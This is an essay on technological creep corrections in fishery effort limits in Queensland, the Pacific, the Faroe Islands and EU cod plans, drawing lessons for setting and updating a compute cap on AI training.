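A creep correction is a scheduled cut in a limit, meant to offset the rise in what each permitted unit achieves. If boats become 3% better at catching prawns each year, the regulator permits about 3% less fishing each year, and effective effort stays level. Queensland wrote such a correction into the rules for its east coast trawl fishery in 2001, and its published records run from the first negotiations to the limits for 2029.

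### How Queensland came to limit effort units

Boats in this fishery trawl for prawns and scallops, mostly inside the Great Barrier Reef World Heritage Area. They land 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes a year, according to the Queensland Government's *Queensland Prawns and Scallops Fishing Power and Catch Rates 2004*. The fleet had 504 licensed boats at the end of 2004, compared with 96 in the neighbouring Northern Prawn Fishery.

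For many years the state tried to limit fishing power with a two-for-one rule. An owner who wanted a more powerful boat had to buy an additional licence and surrender it. The rule slowed the rise in fishing power, but owners kept their old boats longer and the average age of the fleet went up. The rule also did not limit some kinds of creep. For example, an owner could fit satellite navigation to the same boat without surrendering a licence.

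In 2001 the regulators replaced the rule with effort units:

effort units = fishing days × 2.4052 × H^0.7617

H is the number of hull units, a measure of the volume below deck. Because the exponent is less than one, a boat with twice as many hull units uses only about 1.7 times as many effort units per day. A boat of 20 hull units needs 24 effort units for a day's fishing, and a boat of 40 needs 40. If an owner moves 100 days' worth of effort units from the smaller boat to the larger one, the units cover only 60 days. The research agency CSIRO worked out the formula from catches in a single bay, so it may fit other parts of the coast less well.

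The formula deals with one source of creep, the transfer of days from small boats to large ones. It doesn't account for improvements in nets, engines or electronics. The Queensland Government's *ECTF General Effort Review 2004* (2004) describes the yearly reductions that the state, the industry and the Commonwealth (Australia's federal government) agreed on to offset these improvements. The starting point was 1996 fishing effort, about 108,000 days. The industry gave up 5% of those days, a government buyback was to remove another 10% of effort, and the number of units would then fall every year.

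After the first year, the rules would require a review if this reduction was less than 1%, because the fishery might not be sustainable, or if it was 6% or more, because the fishery might not be profitable.

The Commonwealth helped pay for the buyback on condition that the state separately limit trawling in the World Heritage Area, where about 70% of the effort took place. It worried that boats from elsewhere would replace those that had left. The Reef cap began at 2,264,471 units in 2001, and once the fleet had used them all, the area would close until the next year. Regulators cut the cap by 3% in 2002 and again in 2003, to about 2.13 million.

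### A rate borrowed from another fishery

Nobody had measured creep in the Queensland fishery when the negotiators settled on 3%. They extrapolated from the Northern Prawn Fishery, where estimates were higher, and assumed that Queensland's owners adopted new technology more slowly. The guess was reasonable, but the two fleets differed in size, species and rules.

The first measurements came two years after the correction began. In *Comparison of relative fishing power between different sectors*, O'Neill, Courtney and colleagues (2003) used a regression on boats' gear and equipment to estimate changes in fishing power. Between 1989 and 1999, the average boat's fishing power rose by 4% in the scallop sector and by 27% in the shallow-water sector for eastern king prawns, largely because of bigger engines. The Queensland Government later put the annual increase at 0.3% to 2.5%. Its earlier effort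 review had given a lower maximum, 1.6% in one chapter and 1.7% in another, and an average of about 1% for the whole fishery.

The Queensland Government's review recommended assuming creep of 1% a year from then on, which also changed whether the fishery had met its target. The agreed reduction in effort units was 17.5% with creep at 1% a year, and would have been 22.4% with creep at 3%. By the end of 2003, owners held 19.4% fewer units than the 1996 benchmark, so the fishery met the 1% target but would have missed the 3% one.

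The regulators had better evidence for 1% than they had ever had for 3%. But the measurements stopped in 1999, and the buyback had since removed relatively more small boats than large ones, so the average boat was larger. The review recommended getting a newer figure.

*Fishing power increases continue in Queensland's east coast trawl fishery, Australia* (O'Neill and Leigh, 2007) extended the estimates to 2004. The last column below shows how far each sector's fishing power per boat-day would have drifted if regulators had applied the same 1% annual correction to every sector since 1989.

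| Sector | Gain in fishing power, 1989–2004 | Average per year | Drift despite a 1% correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern tiger prawns | 6% | 0.4% | 9% below the 1989 level |
| Southern tiger prawns | 12% | 0.8% | 4% below |
| Saucer scallops | 15% | 0.9% | 1% below |
| Red spot king prawns | 18% | 1.1% | 2% above |
| Eastern king prawns | 46% | 2.6% | 26% above |

The growth of fishing power in the eastern king prawn sector had not slowed. Even if the whole sector had gained 27% by 1999, its fishing power must have risen by about 2.8% a year to reach a 46% gain by 2004. The two studies used different statistical models, so this comparison is rough, but 1% a year was clearly too low for eastern king prawns and too high for northern tiger prawns. Outside closed areas, a crew could use its units anywhere in the fishery, including where its boat had improved most.

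### Taking the cut from people who trade

The Reef cap limited how many units the fleet could use in one area. To reduce the number that owners held, Queensland relied on surrenders. An owner who sold effort units had to surrender 10% of them, and one who sold a whole licence had to surrender 5% of its units. An owner who replaced a boat had to surrender between 67 and 2,931 units, depending on the size of the new one. The negotiators expected these surrenders to remove 3% of all units each year.

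| Reason for surrender | Units in 2001 | Units in 2002 | Units in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of effort units | 35,000 | 10,500 | 9,700 |
| Sale of a licence | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Replacement of a boat | 17,000 | 2,500 | 9,000 |

Owners held a little over three million units, so a 3% reduction would have been roughly 95,000 a year. They surrendered about 22,000 in 2002 and 27,000 in 2003, less than even the 1% minimum.

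The forecast assumed that most surrenders would come from boat replacements, but it predated the buyback, which removed 99 licences. Many of the boats on those licences would probably have needed replacing soon. Trading was also heaviest in the first year, when owners who wanted to leave sold to those who wanted to stay, and it fell once people had the units they needed. Industry representatives told the government that the penalties themselves discouraged trades and new boats. The two-for-one rule had had a similar effect.

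The penalties also fell on the wrong people. Owners who sold a few units lost some of them even if they caught no more prawns, but they could buy better nets and navigation equipment without giving up any. Creep happened across the fleet, so a small cut in every owner's units would have matched it better and produced a predictable total. The cap-and-trade formula that Bornstein and Bedi propose for AI would cut every company's allowance by the same fraction.

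The Queensland Government's review called for a replacement that gave fishers more certainty. By July 2010, the government's *Fisheries (East Coast Trawl) Management Plan 1999* no longer contained the sections that required surrenders on transfers.

### Permits that nobody uses

Cutting permitted effort does not immediately reduce the fleet's actual effort if the cut removes only latent effort, which owners are allowed to use but don't. At the end of 2003, Queensland's owners held 3,108,893 effort units but had used only 2,616,605 (84%) that year. Bad weather, repairs and poor prices kept boats in port, and many owners also had licences for other fisheries.

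How long such a cushion lasts depends on the size of the yearly cut. If use had stayed level, a cut of 3% a year would have taken nearly six years to bring the permitted total down to what the fleet was using, and a cut of 1% would have taken about 17. Creep continues in the meantime. If the cuts exactly match it, effective effort can rise by the ratio of permitted to used units,

3,108,893 / 2,616,605 = 1.19

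or 19%, before the limit restricts the fleet as a whole. A faster rate of creep gets there sooner, but the total rise is the same. Owners who use all their units feel the first cut at once, though they can buy more from owners who don't.

Fishers can also start using idle permits when prices improve. The Queensland Government's *Queensland Sustainable Fisheries Strategy* therefore includes a policy of removing unused entitlements. Under the government's *Trawl fishery (northern region) harvest strategy* (2021), officials also track how many units crews use. If average use over three years is 5% to 15% above its 2019 level, officials must investigate. If it is more than 15% above, they must assess the stock within three months.

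An AI regulator would have the same problem with a generous cap. If the largest training run uses a tenth of the permitted operations, effective computation can grow tenfold before the cap constrains anyone, even if the regulator lowers the cap each year by exactly enough to offset efficiency gains. If efficiency triples each year and developers don't increase the operations they use, that growth takes about two years.

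### What became of the Reef cap

The written agreements on the Reef cap covered only three years. When they ran out, the regulators carried the 2003 cap into 2004 without a cut while they finished the effort review. The fleet had used around 90% of the cap in each of the previous two years, so further cuts of 3% would soon have restricted fishing.

| Year | Reef cap in effort units | Change since 2001 |
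|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2,264,471 | – |
| 2003 | about 2,130,600 | −6% |
| 2009 | 2,320,019 | +2% |
| 2012 | 2,255,663 | −0.4% |
| 2018 | 2,123,661 | −6% |
| 2023 | 2,019,580 | −11% |
| 2029 | 1,901,394 | −16% |

By 2009 the cap was higher than when it began. The management plan lists the new number without giving a reason, but regulators may have changed how they counted units. The increase cancelled both earlier cuts, and the cap did not fall below its 2003 level again until 2018.

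The later cuts were smaller but much steadier. The Queensland Government's *Fisheries (East Coast Trawl) Management Plan 2010* (2010) set out the cap for every year to 2023, lowering it by about 1% a year. Because the numbers were already in the law, nobody had to negotiate each cut, and regulators would have had to change the law to stop one.

From 2001 to 2029, the cap falls by an average of 0.6% a year. If fishing power rises by 1% a year over the same period, the 2029 cap will allow about 11% more effective effort than the original cap did.

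The excess currently makes no difference because the fleet reaches other limits first. Regulators have divided the fishery into six regions, each with its own cap, and the regional caps on the Reef are well below the older Reef cap. The Queensland Government's *Fisheries (Effort Caps) Amendment Declaration 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the older cap has "no material effect on fishing effort at this stage". The state still lowers that cap by 1% a year, partly because the Commonwealth's approval to export the catch depends on the reduction.

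Tiger prawns recovered from 31% of their unfished biomass in the late 1990s to 79% in 2021, above the target of 60%. In 2025 the state raised the northern region's cap by 3.5% and the central region's by 11%. The creep correction probably contributed little to the recovery. The number of units crews used had already fallen by 32% between 1996 and 2003, far more than the correction required, and the Reef cap did not stop anyone from fishing in its first three years.

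To set the regional caps, scientists estimate how many tonnes of each species the fleet can safely take, then calculate how many effort units it needs to catch them. If boats improve, they need fewer units to take the same catch, so recalculating the caps also accounts for creep. But the calculation requires good stock assessments, which depend on assumptions about fishing power. It also leaves room for judgement when a fleet catches several species at once. The government's scientists applied eight methods to eight combinations of species and got 64 possible caps for the two regions.

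Stock assessments in the northern region normally take place every three years. Between assessments, the harvest strategy provides for lowering the cap in proportion to the rise in fishing power, using the average change over the latest five years of estimates. Averaging smooths out odd results but responds slowly. If creep jumped from 1% to 3% a year, the five-year average would be only 1.8% two years later.

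### Adjusting for boat size in the Pacific

A regulator can adjust fishing days for the size of the boat without correcting for creep. In the western and central Pacific, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of island countries, sell purse seiners the right to fish for tuna by the day. Under their Vessel Day Scheme, a day's fishing counts as one day for a boat between 50 and 80 metres long, half a day for a shorter boat, and a day and a half for a longer one.

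These weights account for differences between boats, but they stay the same as boats improve. A 70-metre boat with better sonar still uses one day of the limit for each day it fishes. The member countries can lower the total number of days, but the scheme has no automatic cut to offset creep. Hoyle's estimates of creep for purse seiners that fish around floating objects in this area range from 2.1% to 3.5% a year. At those rates, after ten years boats would catch between 23% and 41% more from the same stock in the same number of days.

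### How large the cut should be

Let cap₀ be the limit in the base year and g the yearly gain in what one unit achieves, so that g is 0.03 for a gain of 3%. After t years, one unit does the work of (1 + g)ᵗ base-year units. The effective limit is therefore

cap_t × (1 + g)ᵗ

To keep this equal to cap₀, the regulator sets

cap_t = cap₀ / (1 + g)ᵗ

If the annual gain is g, each year's limit is the previous one divided by 1 + g, a cut of g/(1 + g). For a gain of 3%, the cut is 2.91%.

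Queensland simply cut the Reef cap by 3%. By 2003 this had made it about 3,800 units lower than the exact formula would have, a difference of less than 0.2%. The shortcut works because multiplying a limit by 1 − g while each unit improves by 1 + g leaves

(1 − g)(1 + g) = 1 − g²

of the effective limit, and g² is tiny when g is small. For larger gains it isn't.

| Yearly gain | Correct yearly cut | Effect of cutting by the gain itself for five years |
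|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | Effective limit 0.05% too low |
| 3% | 2.9% | 0.4% too low |
| 20% | 16.7% | 18% too low |
| 50% | 33.3% | 76% too low |
| 100% | 50% | Cap reaches zero in the first year |
| 200% | 66.7% | Impossible, since no cap can fall by 200% |

A rule for AI should therefore state the formula for lowering the cap. An instruction to lower it "in proportion" to efficiency is clear enough for a prawn fishery, where gains are small. But if efficiency rises by 200%, the instruction could mean a cut of two thirds or a cut of 200%, which is impossible.

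### A correction for an AI cap

If compute efficiency triples every year, g is 200% and the cap has to fall to a third of its previous level each year. The table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, and also shows the schedule if efficiency doubles every year.

| Years since the base year | Cap if gains are threefold (FLOP) | Cap if gains are twofold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
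| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 6.3 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²² |

If gains are threefold each year, the cap falls to 1/27 of its starting level in three years. After a little over four years, it reaches 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which the draft currently requires no approval. The regulator would have to lower that threshold too, along with the size limit for unmonitored clusters. After five years, 16 H100 chips could complete the largest permitted training run in about three days.

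Even after cuts this large, a developer with up-to-date methods could still build the same model as in the base year. The burden would fall on those whose methods had not kept up. A Queensland owner who never upgrades loses about 1% of their fishing each year under a 1% correction, whereas an AI developer still using three-year-old methods would be left with 1/27 of the effective computation it started with. Some of the best methods are trade secrets, so if the regulator based the correction on progress at the leading companies, smaller developers might be unable to catch up legally.

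Yearly adjustments are too infrequent for gains this fast, because the effective limit would triple between them. To keep the drift between adjustments below 10%, a fishery with 3% annual creep needs a new limit about every three years, while an AI regulator facing threefold annual gains needs one about every 32 days. Cutting the limit by just under 9% each month would offset those gains.

A large training run can last for months, so a cap that is cut monthly would fall while the run was under way. The simplest solution is probably to hold each run to the cap in force on the day it starts. The regulator would then have to define the start strictly, or developers would start nominal runs early to claim the higher limit and do most of the training later.

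### When the estimate is wrong or out of date

If the regulator assumes a gain of g_a and the true gain is g, the effective limit after t years differs from the intended one by a factor of

((1 + g) / (1 + g_a))ᵗ

If a fishery regulator assumes annual gains of 1% when they are actually 3%, the limit will be 10% too high after five years ((1.03/1.01)⁵ = 1.10). If an AI regulator assumes twofold annual gains when they are actually threefold, the limit will be 7.6 times the intended level after five years ((3/2)⁵ = 7.6). After ten years, the fishing limit would be 22% too high and the AI limit would be 58 times the intended level.

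Overestimating the gains also causes a large error. If the AI regulator assumes threefold gains each year and the actual gains are twofold, the effective limit after five years is only 13% of the intended one. A regulator that fears a catastrophe may still choose to assume a high rate and accept that it will forbid some harmless work.

If the true gain were threefold, the regulator would have to estimate it as at least 2.94-fold for an AI cap to be as accurate as the fishery limit that ends up 10% over. Estimates of the yearly gains in training efficiency and in the cost of running models range from about twofold to threefold, so nobody can choose a rate that precisely in advance. A fixed schedule lasting many years, like the one Queensland wrote into law in 2010, is therefore a poor fit for AI unless the regulator regularly checks it against new measurements.

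Measuring again stops the error from growing. But if the figures are always two years old, the effective limit stays too high by a factor of (1 + g)², which is nine if the gains are threefold each year.

A regulator can reduce this error by projecting the old measurement forward. If it assumes twofold gains in each of the two missing years and the actual gains are threefold, the cap is (3/2)², or 2.25, times too loose. That error is still large, but it is much smaller than ninefold, and it doesn't build up over time because each new measurement replaces an old projection.

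Queensland's regulators worked with much older data. In 2004 they were considering a rate based on boats up to 1999, and they froze the Reef cap while they decided. Creep was 1% to 3% a year, so a one-year freeze raised the effective limit only slightly. A one-year freeze on an AI cap could triple the effective limit, so it is important to decide beforehand who may grant one.

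## Who sets the correction: fishing days in the Faroe Islands

Queensland wrote a rate of creep into its rules and then measured it. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing Danish territory of about 50,000 people, set the number of fishing days by a new political decision each year and had no reliable measure of how much more boats were catching per fishing day. Seafood made up over 94% of the islands' goods exports in 2012, so every cut in fishing days affected the whole economy.

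### Two years of catch quotas

The Faroese economy nearly collapsed in 1992, and in 1994 the government introduced individual transferable quotas. Each owner held a share of the catch limit for each species and could sell it. The quotas lasted two years (Hegland and Hopkins, 2014, *Towards a new fisheries effort management system for the Faroe Islands?*). Cod, haddock and saithe, a relative of cod, live on the same grounds and end up in the same nets. A crew that had used up its cod quota but still had saithe quota could either stop fishing or go on catching cod it wasn't allowed to land. Discarding was illegal, but many crews threw the extra fish overboard or misreported it.

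The quotas were also expensive to administer, and the fishing industry resisted them. Many people believed that Denmark had imposed them as a condition of its financial rescue of the islands.

The authorities had been generous with the quotas too. Scientists recommended no cod fishing in 1994, according to *Cod (Gadus morhua) in Subdivision 5.b.1 (Faroe Plateau)* (2025) by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic. The authorities set a quota of 8,500 tonnes and raised it to 12,500 during the year. The pressure to allow more fishing than scientists advised therefore began before the islands limited fishing days.

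### How the fishing days work

Officials, scientists and industry representatives quickly designed a replacement together, and it took effect in 1996. They wanted the fleet to take no more than 33% of each of the three stocks a year, counted in fish, which they translated into a fishing mortality (F) of 0.45. This F is the instantaneous rate that specialists use. Some fish die of natural causes before a boat can catch them, so the share caught is smaller than the rate. With natural mortality at 0.2, the value ICES assumes for cod and saithe, it is

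0.45 / (0.45 + 0.2) × (1 − e^−(0.45 + 0.2)) = 0.33

The rules divide the fleet into groups, such as trawlers, longliners and coastal boats above and below 15 tonnes. Each group gets a number of days meant to let it catch a set share of each species. In most groups, every vessel gets the same number. Part-time coastal fishers share a pool of days and have to stop when it runs out.

Conversion keys let owners exchange one kind of fishing day for another. The owner of a small longliner can swap one day for two days of jigging, fishing with lines that jerk the hooks up and down. A day allocated for the inner grounds is worth three in waters deeper than 200 metres. Other keys adjust for vessel size, engine power and gear when owners trade days between groups. Like the boat-length weights in the Pacific, these keys stay the same as boats improve.

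The rules also keep trawlers out of most waters within 12 nautical miles of the coast and close other areas for all or part of the year, partly to protect young and spawning fish. The designers meant to hold the fleet's capacity at its 1997 level, but the permit system failed to restrain it, according to Grétarsson and Danielsen (2014) in *The Faroese Effort Quota Management System*.

Fishing days largely solved the problem that had ended the quotas. Crews may sell whatever they catch, so they have little reason to discard fish or lie about the species. Scientists also get better catch data as a result.

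### From the June reports to the August vote

Until 2019, the fishing year began on 1 September. Each June the minister of fisheries received one report from the Faroe Marine Research Institute and another from the Committee on Fishing Days, whose members, apart from the chair, all came from the catching sector. The minister then drafted a bill, which was usually closer to the committee's view than to the institute's. A council representing the wider fishing industry commented on the bill, and parliament had to vote by 18 August.

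The institute's scientists were the only people outside the industry with a formal advisory role. Hegland and Hopkins looked for an environmental group to interview in 2012 and couldn't find one. They think the lack of such groups pushed the scientists into advocating for the fish, which made the scientists' advice look political.

The two sides reported separately, so neither had much reason to compromise. One observer told Hegland and Hopkins that a side that conceded too much risked weakening its position. The minister could then choose any number between the two recommendations.

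### Two reasons to cut days

The catching sector accepted that the number of fishing days should fall as boats improved, and creep was usually estimated at 2% to 4% a year. But it did not accept cutting days when a stock shrank. Industry representatives believed that the original number of days had been right and that crews would switch to other species when cod became scarce. The scientists thought the original number had been too high because its designers had handed out enough days to get everybody to agree.

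A creep correction can't settle this dispute, because it only keeps fishing mortality at its starting level. If the first allocation produced a mortality of 0.6, a perfect correction would keep it at 0.6.

The two sides also disagreed about latent effort, the fishing days that crews left unused. Both accepted that crews did this when fish were too scarce to pay for the trip. The industry took this to mean that the system regulated itself, while the scientists took it as proof that there were too many days.

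The industry's mechanism is real, but creep weakens it. If p is the price of a tonne of fish and c is the cost of a day at sea, a day pays when p × q × D is greater than c, or when

D > c / (p × q)

D is the density of fish and q is catchability, as before. If q rises by 3% a year, after ten years a crew can still make money at a density 25% lower than at the start. Cheaper fuel has the same effect. In a mixed fishery, income from plentiful saithe can also cover the cost of a trip that catches some of the last cod.

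*Effort regulation of the demersal fisheries at the Faroe Islands* (Jákupsstovu, Cruz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the first ten years and found no evidence that fleets switched between the three species according to their abundance. It also concluded that the first allocation had been too large.

### A 2% cut and no measurement

In August 2007 parliament unanimously cut fishing days by 2%. In the government's announcement, *Broad support for reduction of effort in Faroese fisheries* (Vinnumálaráðið, 2007), the minister, Bjørn Kalsø, presented the year's measures as a response to the apparent decline of cod, although the cut looks like a creep correction. The announcement attributes earlier cuts, which had removed over 20% of the days since 1996, to rising efficiency.

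A 20% cut over eleven years offsets creep of about 2% a year. If creep was 4% a year, the remaining days gave the fleet about 23% more fishing power than the original number had. The government didn't know which rate was closer, and Kalsø promised an expert committee to find out how much efficiency had changed. Several years later, scientists still considered it a major flaw that there was no credible system for monitoring effective effort.

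Fishing mortality on saithe rose from 0.35 to 0.52 between 1996 and 2007, according to ICES's *Saithe (Pollachius virens) in Division 5.b (Faroes grounds)* (2025), even though the government was cutting fishing days. The boats may have improved, or crews may have used previously unused days or spent more of their time on saithe. Without a measure of effective effort, a regulator can't tell how much each contributed.

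The missing data also made cuts harder to defend. Efficiency had grown at different rates in different fleet groups, and owners of traditional coastal boats didn't believe theirs had grown at all. An official complained to Hegland and Hopkins that the only method they had was a "lawnmower-model", which took the same share from everyone. The islands already had separate fleet groups, so they could have set a correction for each if they had known the rates.

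### What happened to the cod

Hegland and Hopkins calculated that mortality from 1987 to 2011 averaged 0.54 for cod, 0.30 for haddock and 0.44 for saithe. The average of the three, 0.43, is close to the target of 0.45, but the target applied to each stock separately, so low mortality among haddock doesn't offset high mortality among cod.

Those averages also include nine years before the islands adopted fishing days. In ICES's more recent estimates, mortality on cod averaged 0.49 from 1987 to 1995 and 0.61 from 1996 to 2011. Mortality was above 0.45 in 15 of the first 16 years of fishing days. These estimates may somewhat overstate the increase, because misreporting under the quotas could have made mortality in 1994 and 1995 look lower than it was.

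| Year | Scientists' advice for cod | Catch (tonnes) | Fishing mortality | Spawning stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Lowest possible mortality | 40,422 | 0.68 | 84,452 |
| 2002 | Under 22,000 tonnes | 38,834 | 0.77 | 57,960 |
| 2008 | No fishing | 7,315 | 0.49 | 19,637 |
| 2017 | Up to 2,800 tonnes | 5,360 | 0.33 | 24,320 |
| 2019 | Up to 9,354 tonnes | 20,609 | 1.05 | 28,580 |
| 2022 | Up to 2,206 tonnes | 4,656 | 0.64 | 10,417 |
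| 2025 | Up to 2,848 tonnes | 9,514 (estimate) | 0.57 | 20,958 |

The industry blamed the decline of cod on changes in the natural environment. Its representatives pointed out that large cuts in fishing days had not brought the cod back, and that scientists had failed to predict the stock's rapid recovery in the mid-1990s. They also noted that saithe had stayed healthy through years of what scientists called overfishing.

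The environment clearly has a large effect on how many young cod survive. In 1992 a spawning stock of about 17,700 tonnes produced nearly 28 million cod that survived to age one, while in 2013 a stock of almost the same size produced about 3 million. No limit on fishing days could have made up for a difference that large.

But poor survival of young fish is a reason to fish less, and fishing mortality stayed above the target for most of the decline. Some of the cuts removed days that nobody was using, so their failure doesn't show that fishing was harmless either.

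The events of 2019 are especially hard to reconcile with a system that regulates itself. The spawning stock had grown by 18% in two years, and the catch nearly quadrupled. Fishing killed about 60% of the cod aged three to seven that year, and the spawning stock fell from 28,580 to 15,439 tonnes by 2020. The catch was larger than the fall in the stock, so the environment can't have been the main cause of the decline.

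The industry has a better case on saithe. In 2012 ICES estimated that a fishing mortality of 0.28 would give the largest long-term catch. It has since raised that figure to 0.38, so the earlier standard was probably too strict. But the spawning stock fell by two thirds between 2004 and 2013. ICES now describes the stock as above the safe level, which is the 2013 low point.

### A rule for fishing days, and an exception

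In 2011 a working group of mostly scientists drafted a plan to lower mortality in steps, but three years later it was still waiting for political approval. In 2017 parliament passed a broader reform, which took effect in 2018 and was supposed to bring back catch quotas for the larger vessels. *Fishing for Sustainability* (Danielsen 2020) reports that the authorities postponed those quotas indefinitely after a change of government. Danielsen thinks governments kept the fishing days partly to avoid job losses. Unemployment had reached 40% in some villages in the 1990s, but by 2017 it was at a record low.

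A new law, in force since January 2020, keeps fishing days for mixed fisheries and uses quotas for fisheries that catch a single stock, according to Faroese Seafood's *Fisheries Management in the Faroe Islands*. In 2021 the authorities began to follow a management plan with a control rule for the number of days.

The shipowners' association says days for most groups have fallen by about 40% under the plan, according to *Næstan øll mæla frá at geva bólki 5 B eyka fiskidagar*, an August 2026 article on the Faroese news site in.fo. If that figure is right, the rule cut days by twice as much in about five years as yearly bargaining had in the first eleven. The rule may not be the only cause, because the cod stock was also in a much worse state by then.

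The scientific basis for the rule is weak, however. The Faroese authorities have not asked ICES to evaluate it, and ICES says it cannot quantify how fishing effort relates to mortality for cod or saithe. It recommends a catch in tonnes but cannot say how many fishing days that catch would take. Cod have recovered somewhat since 2022, which ICES attributes to better survival of young fish.

The rule faced a political test in August 2026, when part-time coastal boats used up their pool of days. The fisheries minister, Bárður á Steig Nielsen, proposed giving them 750 more. The small coastal boats' allocation had already fallen from an initial 22,000 days to 6,808 in 2025, according to Norðlýsið's *Útróður ein føroysk vinna og siðvenja undir trýsti*.

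The research institute advised against the extra days, and so did most of the industry. The shipowners argued that every group should follow the same rules. The fishermen's union pointed out that the plan had helped Faroese fisheries gain certification from the Marine Stewardship Council, which labels sustainable seafood. Certification had opened markets for haddock in Britain and for saithe in France and Germany. In July the public broadcaster, Kringvarp Føroya, had warned in *Fleiri fiskidagar kunnu kosta marknaðir* (2026) that extra days would breach the plan and that the islands could lose the certification as a result. If the government was going to risk the certification anyway, the union wanted 15% more days for another group.

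On 26 August parliament backed the proposal by 22 votes to 7 at its second reading, with a third still to come, according to in.fo's *22 atkvøddu fyri 750 eyka fiskidøgum*. The extra catch would be about 330 tonnes, small next to the total 2025 cod catch of over 9,000 tonnes. The precedent may matter more than the catch, because the union's demand shows how one exception leads other groups to ask for their own.

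### Formula, agency or negotiation for an AI cap

The Faroese dispute would probably recur under a cap on AI computation. A company could sincerely support lowering the cap to offset efficiency gains and still oppose any change to the starting level. If governments had set that level too high to win companies' agreement, the correction would preserve the mistake. The two decisions therefore merit separate procedures. A formula can set the yearly or monthly correction, but elected governments should decide whether to change the level itself, because that requires judging how much danger is acceptable.

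Yearly bargaining is too slow to set the correction. Under the old Faroese calendar, advice given in June had to last until the end of August the next year, almost 15 months later. If compute efficiency triples every year, it grows about fourfold in that time.

In the Faroes, those who wanted fewer fishing days had to win a vote, but a formula would lower the cap automatically unless somebody won a vote to stop it. The 750 extra days show that a parliament can override a rule, so a law might require a larger majority for exceptions or make them expire within weeks. Outside pressure can also help. Faroese exporters defended the rule because they would lose customers without it, and AI companies might defend a cap if their access to chips or foreign markets depended on compliance.

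Somebody still has to supply the rate for the formula. The Faroese record offers little evidence of how well an independent agency would do this, because the research institute had no power to set the number of days and could only advise. The record does suggest keeping the measurement of efficiency separate from arguing for a lower cap, since Faroese scientists did both and the industry came to distrust their models.

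Hegland and Hopkins recommend that scientists and the industry work on the advice together, and that outside experts review the data on fishing effort. For AI, companies could comment on the tests and challenge the results, but an agency with its own staff and computers should publish the final figure. If companies had a majority on the body that set the rate, as the catching sector did on the Committee on Fishing Days, they would have an obvious interest in setting it low.

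The data would be harder to get for AI than in the Faroes. Hegland and Hopkins thought the islands could measure creep fairly easily, because the fleet was small and the authorities already tracked it closely. An AI regulator would depend on training records that companies hold and seldom publish. A rule could require the regulator to assume a high rate of efficiency gains until the companies provide evidence for a lower one. AI companies would then have a reason to open their records, unlike Faroese owners, who lost nothing when nobody measured creep.

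## Checking whether a limit worked: days at sea in European waters

The Faroese government knew how many fishing days it had cut, but not how much the cuts had reduced fishing. The European Union had better data when it limited days at sea to protect cod, and in 2011 its scientific advisers checked the results in detail. Fishing mortality (F) had barely fallen since the latest plan began, and technological creep was probably a small part of the reason.

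### Following a cut from the permit to the fish

A regulator can check an effort limit by comparing the effort it permitted, the effort crews used, and the resulting fishing mortality:

F = permitted effort × (used effort / permitted effort) × (F / used effort)

This is true by definition, but it helps show where a cut lost its effect. Suppose a regulator cuts permitted effort from 10,000 days to 7,500. Crews used 8,000 days before the cut and now use all 7,500, and F falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Permitted effort fell by 25%, but used effort fell by only about 6%, because much of the cut removed latent effort. Mortality per day rose by 4%, so F fell by only 2.5%.

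The last ratio, F divided by used effort, is the fleet's catchability. Creep raises it. Retargeting also raises it, without new equipment, because crews spend their remaining days where the fish they want are densest. Selective nets and closed areas lower the ratio, and an error in the estimate of F can move it either way.

Even when F clearly falls, the limit may not be the cause. Fuel prices, scrapping schemes and other rules may have changed at the same time. The best check is a comparison with similar boats outside the limit, but there may not be any. STECF's *Evaluation of multi-annual plans for cod in Irish Sea, Kattegat, North Sea* (2011) describes this problem in Scotland, where the whole fleet took part in a cod-avoidance scheme. (STECF is the committee of scientists and economists that advises the European Commission on fisheries.)

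### Two plans for cod

In February 2003 the EU began to limit how many days a month boats of 10 metres or more could fish in the North Sea and nearby waters. A recovery plan followed in 2004 for cod stocks in the North Sea, the Irish Sea, the Kattegat between Denmark and Sweden, and the waters west of Scotland. It sorted boats into 39 categories by their gear and catch. *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan* (Kraak, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) reports that some categories allowed more fishing effort to boats with smaller meshes, which gave owners a reason to fit nets that let fewer young fish escape.

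In December 2008, the Council of the European Union replaced this plan with *Council Regulation (EC) No 1342/2008*. The regulation acknowledges that none of the four stocks showed clear signs of recovery, although the North Sea stock had improved somewhat, and calls the reduction in catches "far from sufficient".

From 2009 the new plan limited effort in kilowatt-days. A boat with a 300-kilowatt engine that stayed out for 30 hours used 600 kilowatt-days, because part of a 24-hour period counted as a whole day. The long-term target for F was 0.4. In the North Sea, F had to fall to 75% of its 2008 level in 2009 and to 65% in 2010, and permitted effort for the main cod-catching gears had to fall in the same proportion. The plan also kept yearly limits on how much cod crews could land.

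Governments could give some of the fishing effort back to boats that avoided cod, for example by using selective nets or staying out of areas with many cod. They could also ask the EU to exempt groups of boats whose catch contained no more than 1.5% cod.

The 2011 evaluation covered the plan's first two years:

| Cod stock | Change in fishing mortality after 2008 | Spawning stock in 2010 (tonnes) | Minimum level in the plan (tonnes) |
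|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | 3% lower by 2010 | about 54,700 | 70,000 |
| Kattegat | Unknown | about 1,000 | 6,400 |
| West of Scotland | No clear trend | about 6,200 | 14,000 |
| Irish Sea | No clear reduction | Lowest on record | 6,000 |

STECF thought it was too early to judge the plan's medium-term effects, but concluded that the plan was not reducing F by as much as it required. The 3% fall in the North Sea was too small to distinguish from zero, given the uncertainty of the estimates.

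### Why mortality barely fell

The effort fleets used fell considerably before 2009, largely because of scrapping schemes and the earlier plan, but then levelled off. One reason was that governments could choose average effort in either 2004–2006 or 2005–2007 as their baseline, and in most cases boats were already fishing less than that by 2008. If a fleet averaged 100 units of effort in the baseline years and used 80 in 2008, a 25% cut from the baseline would allow 75 units, only 6% less than in 2008. Some governments also calculated the baseline by one method and the effort used by another, which allowed more fishing than the plan intended.

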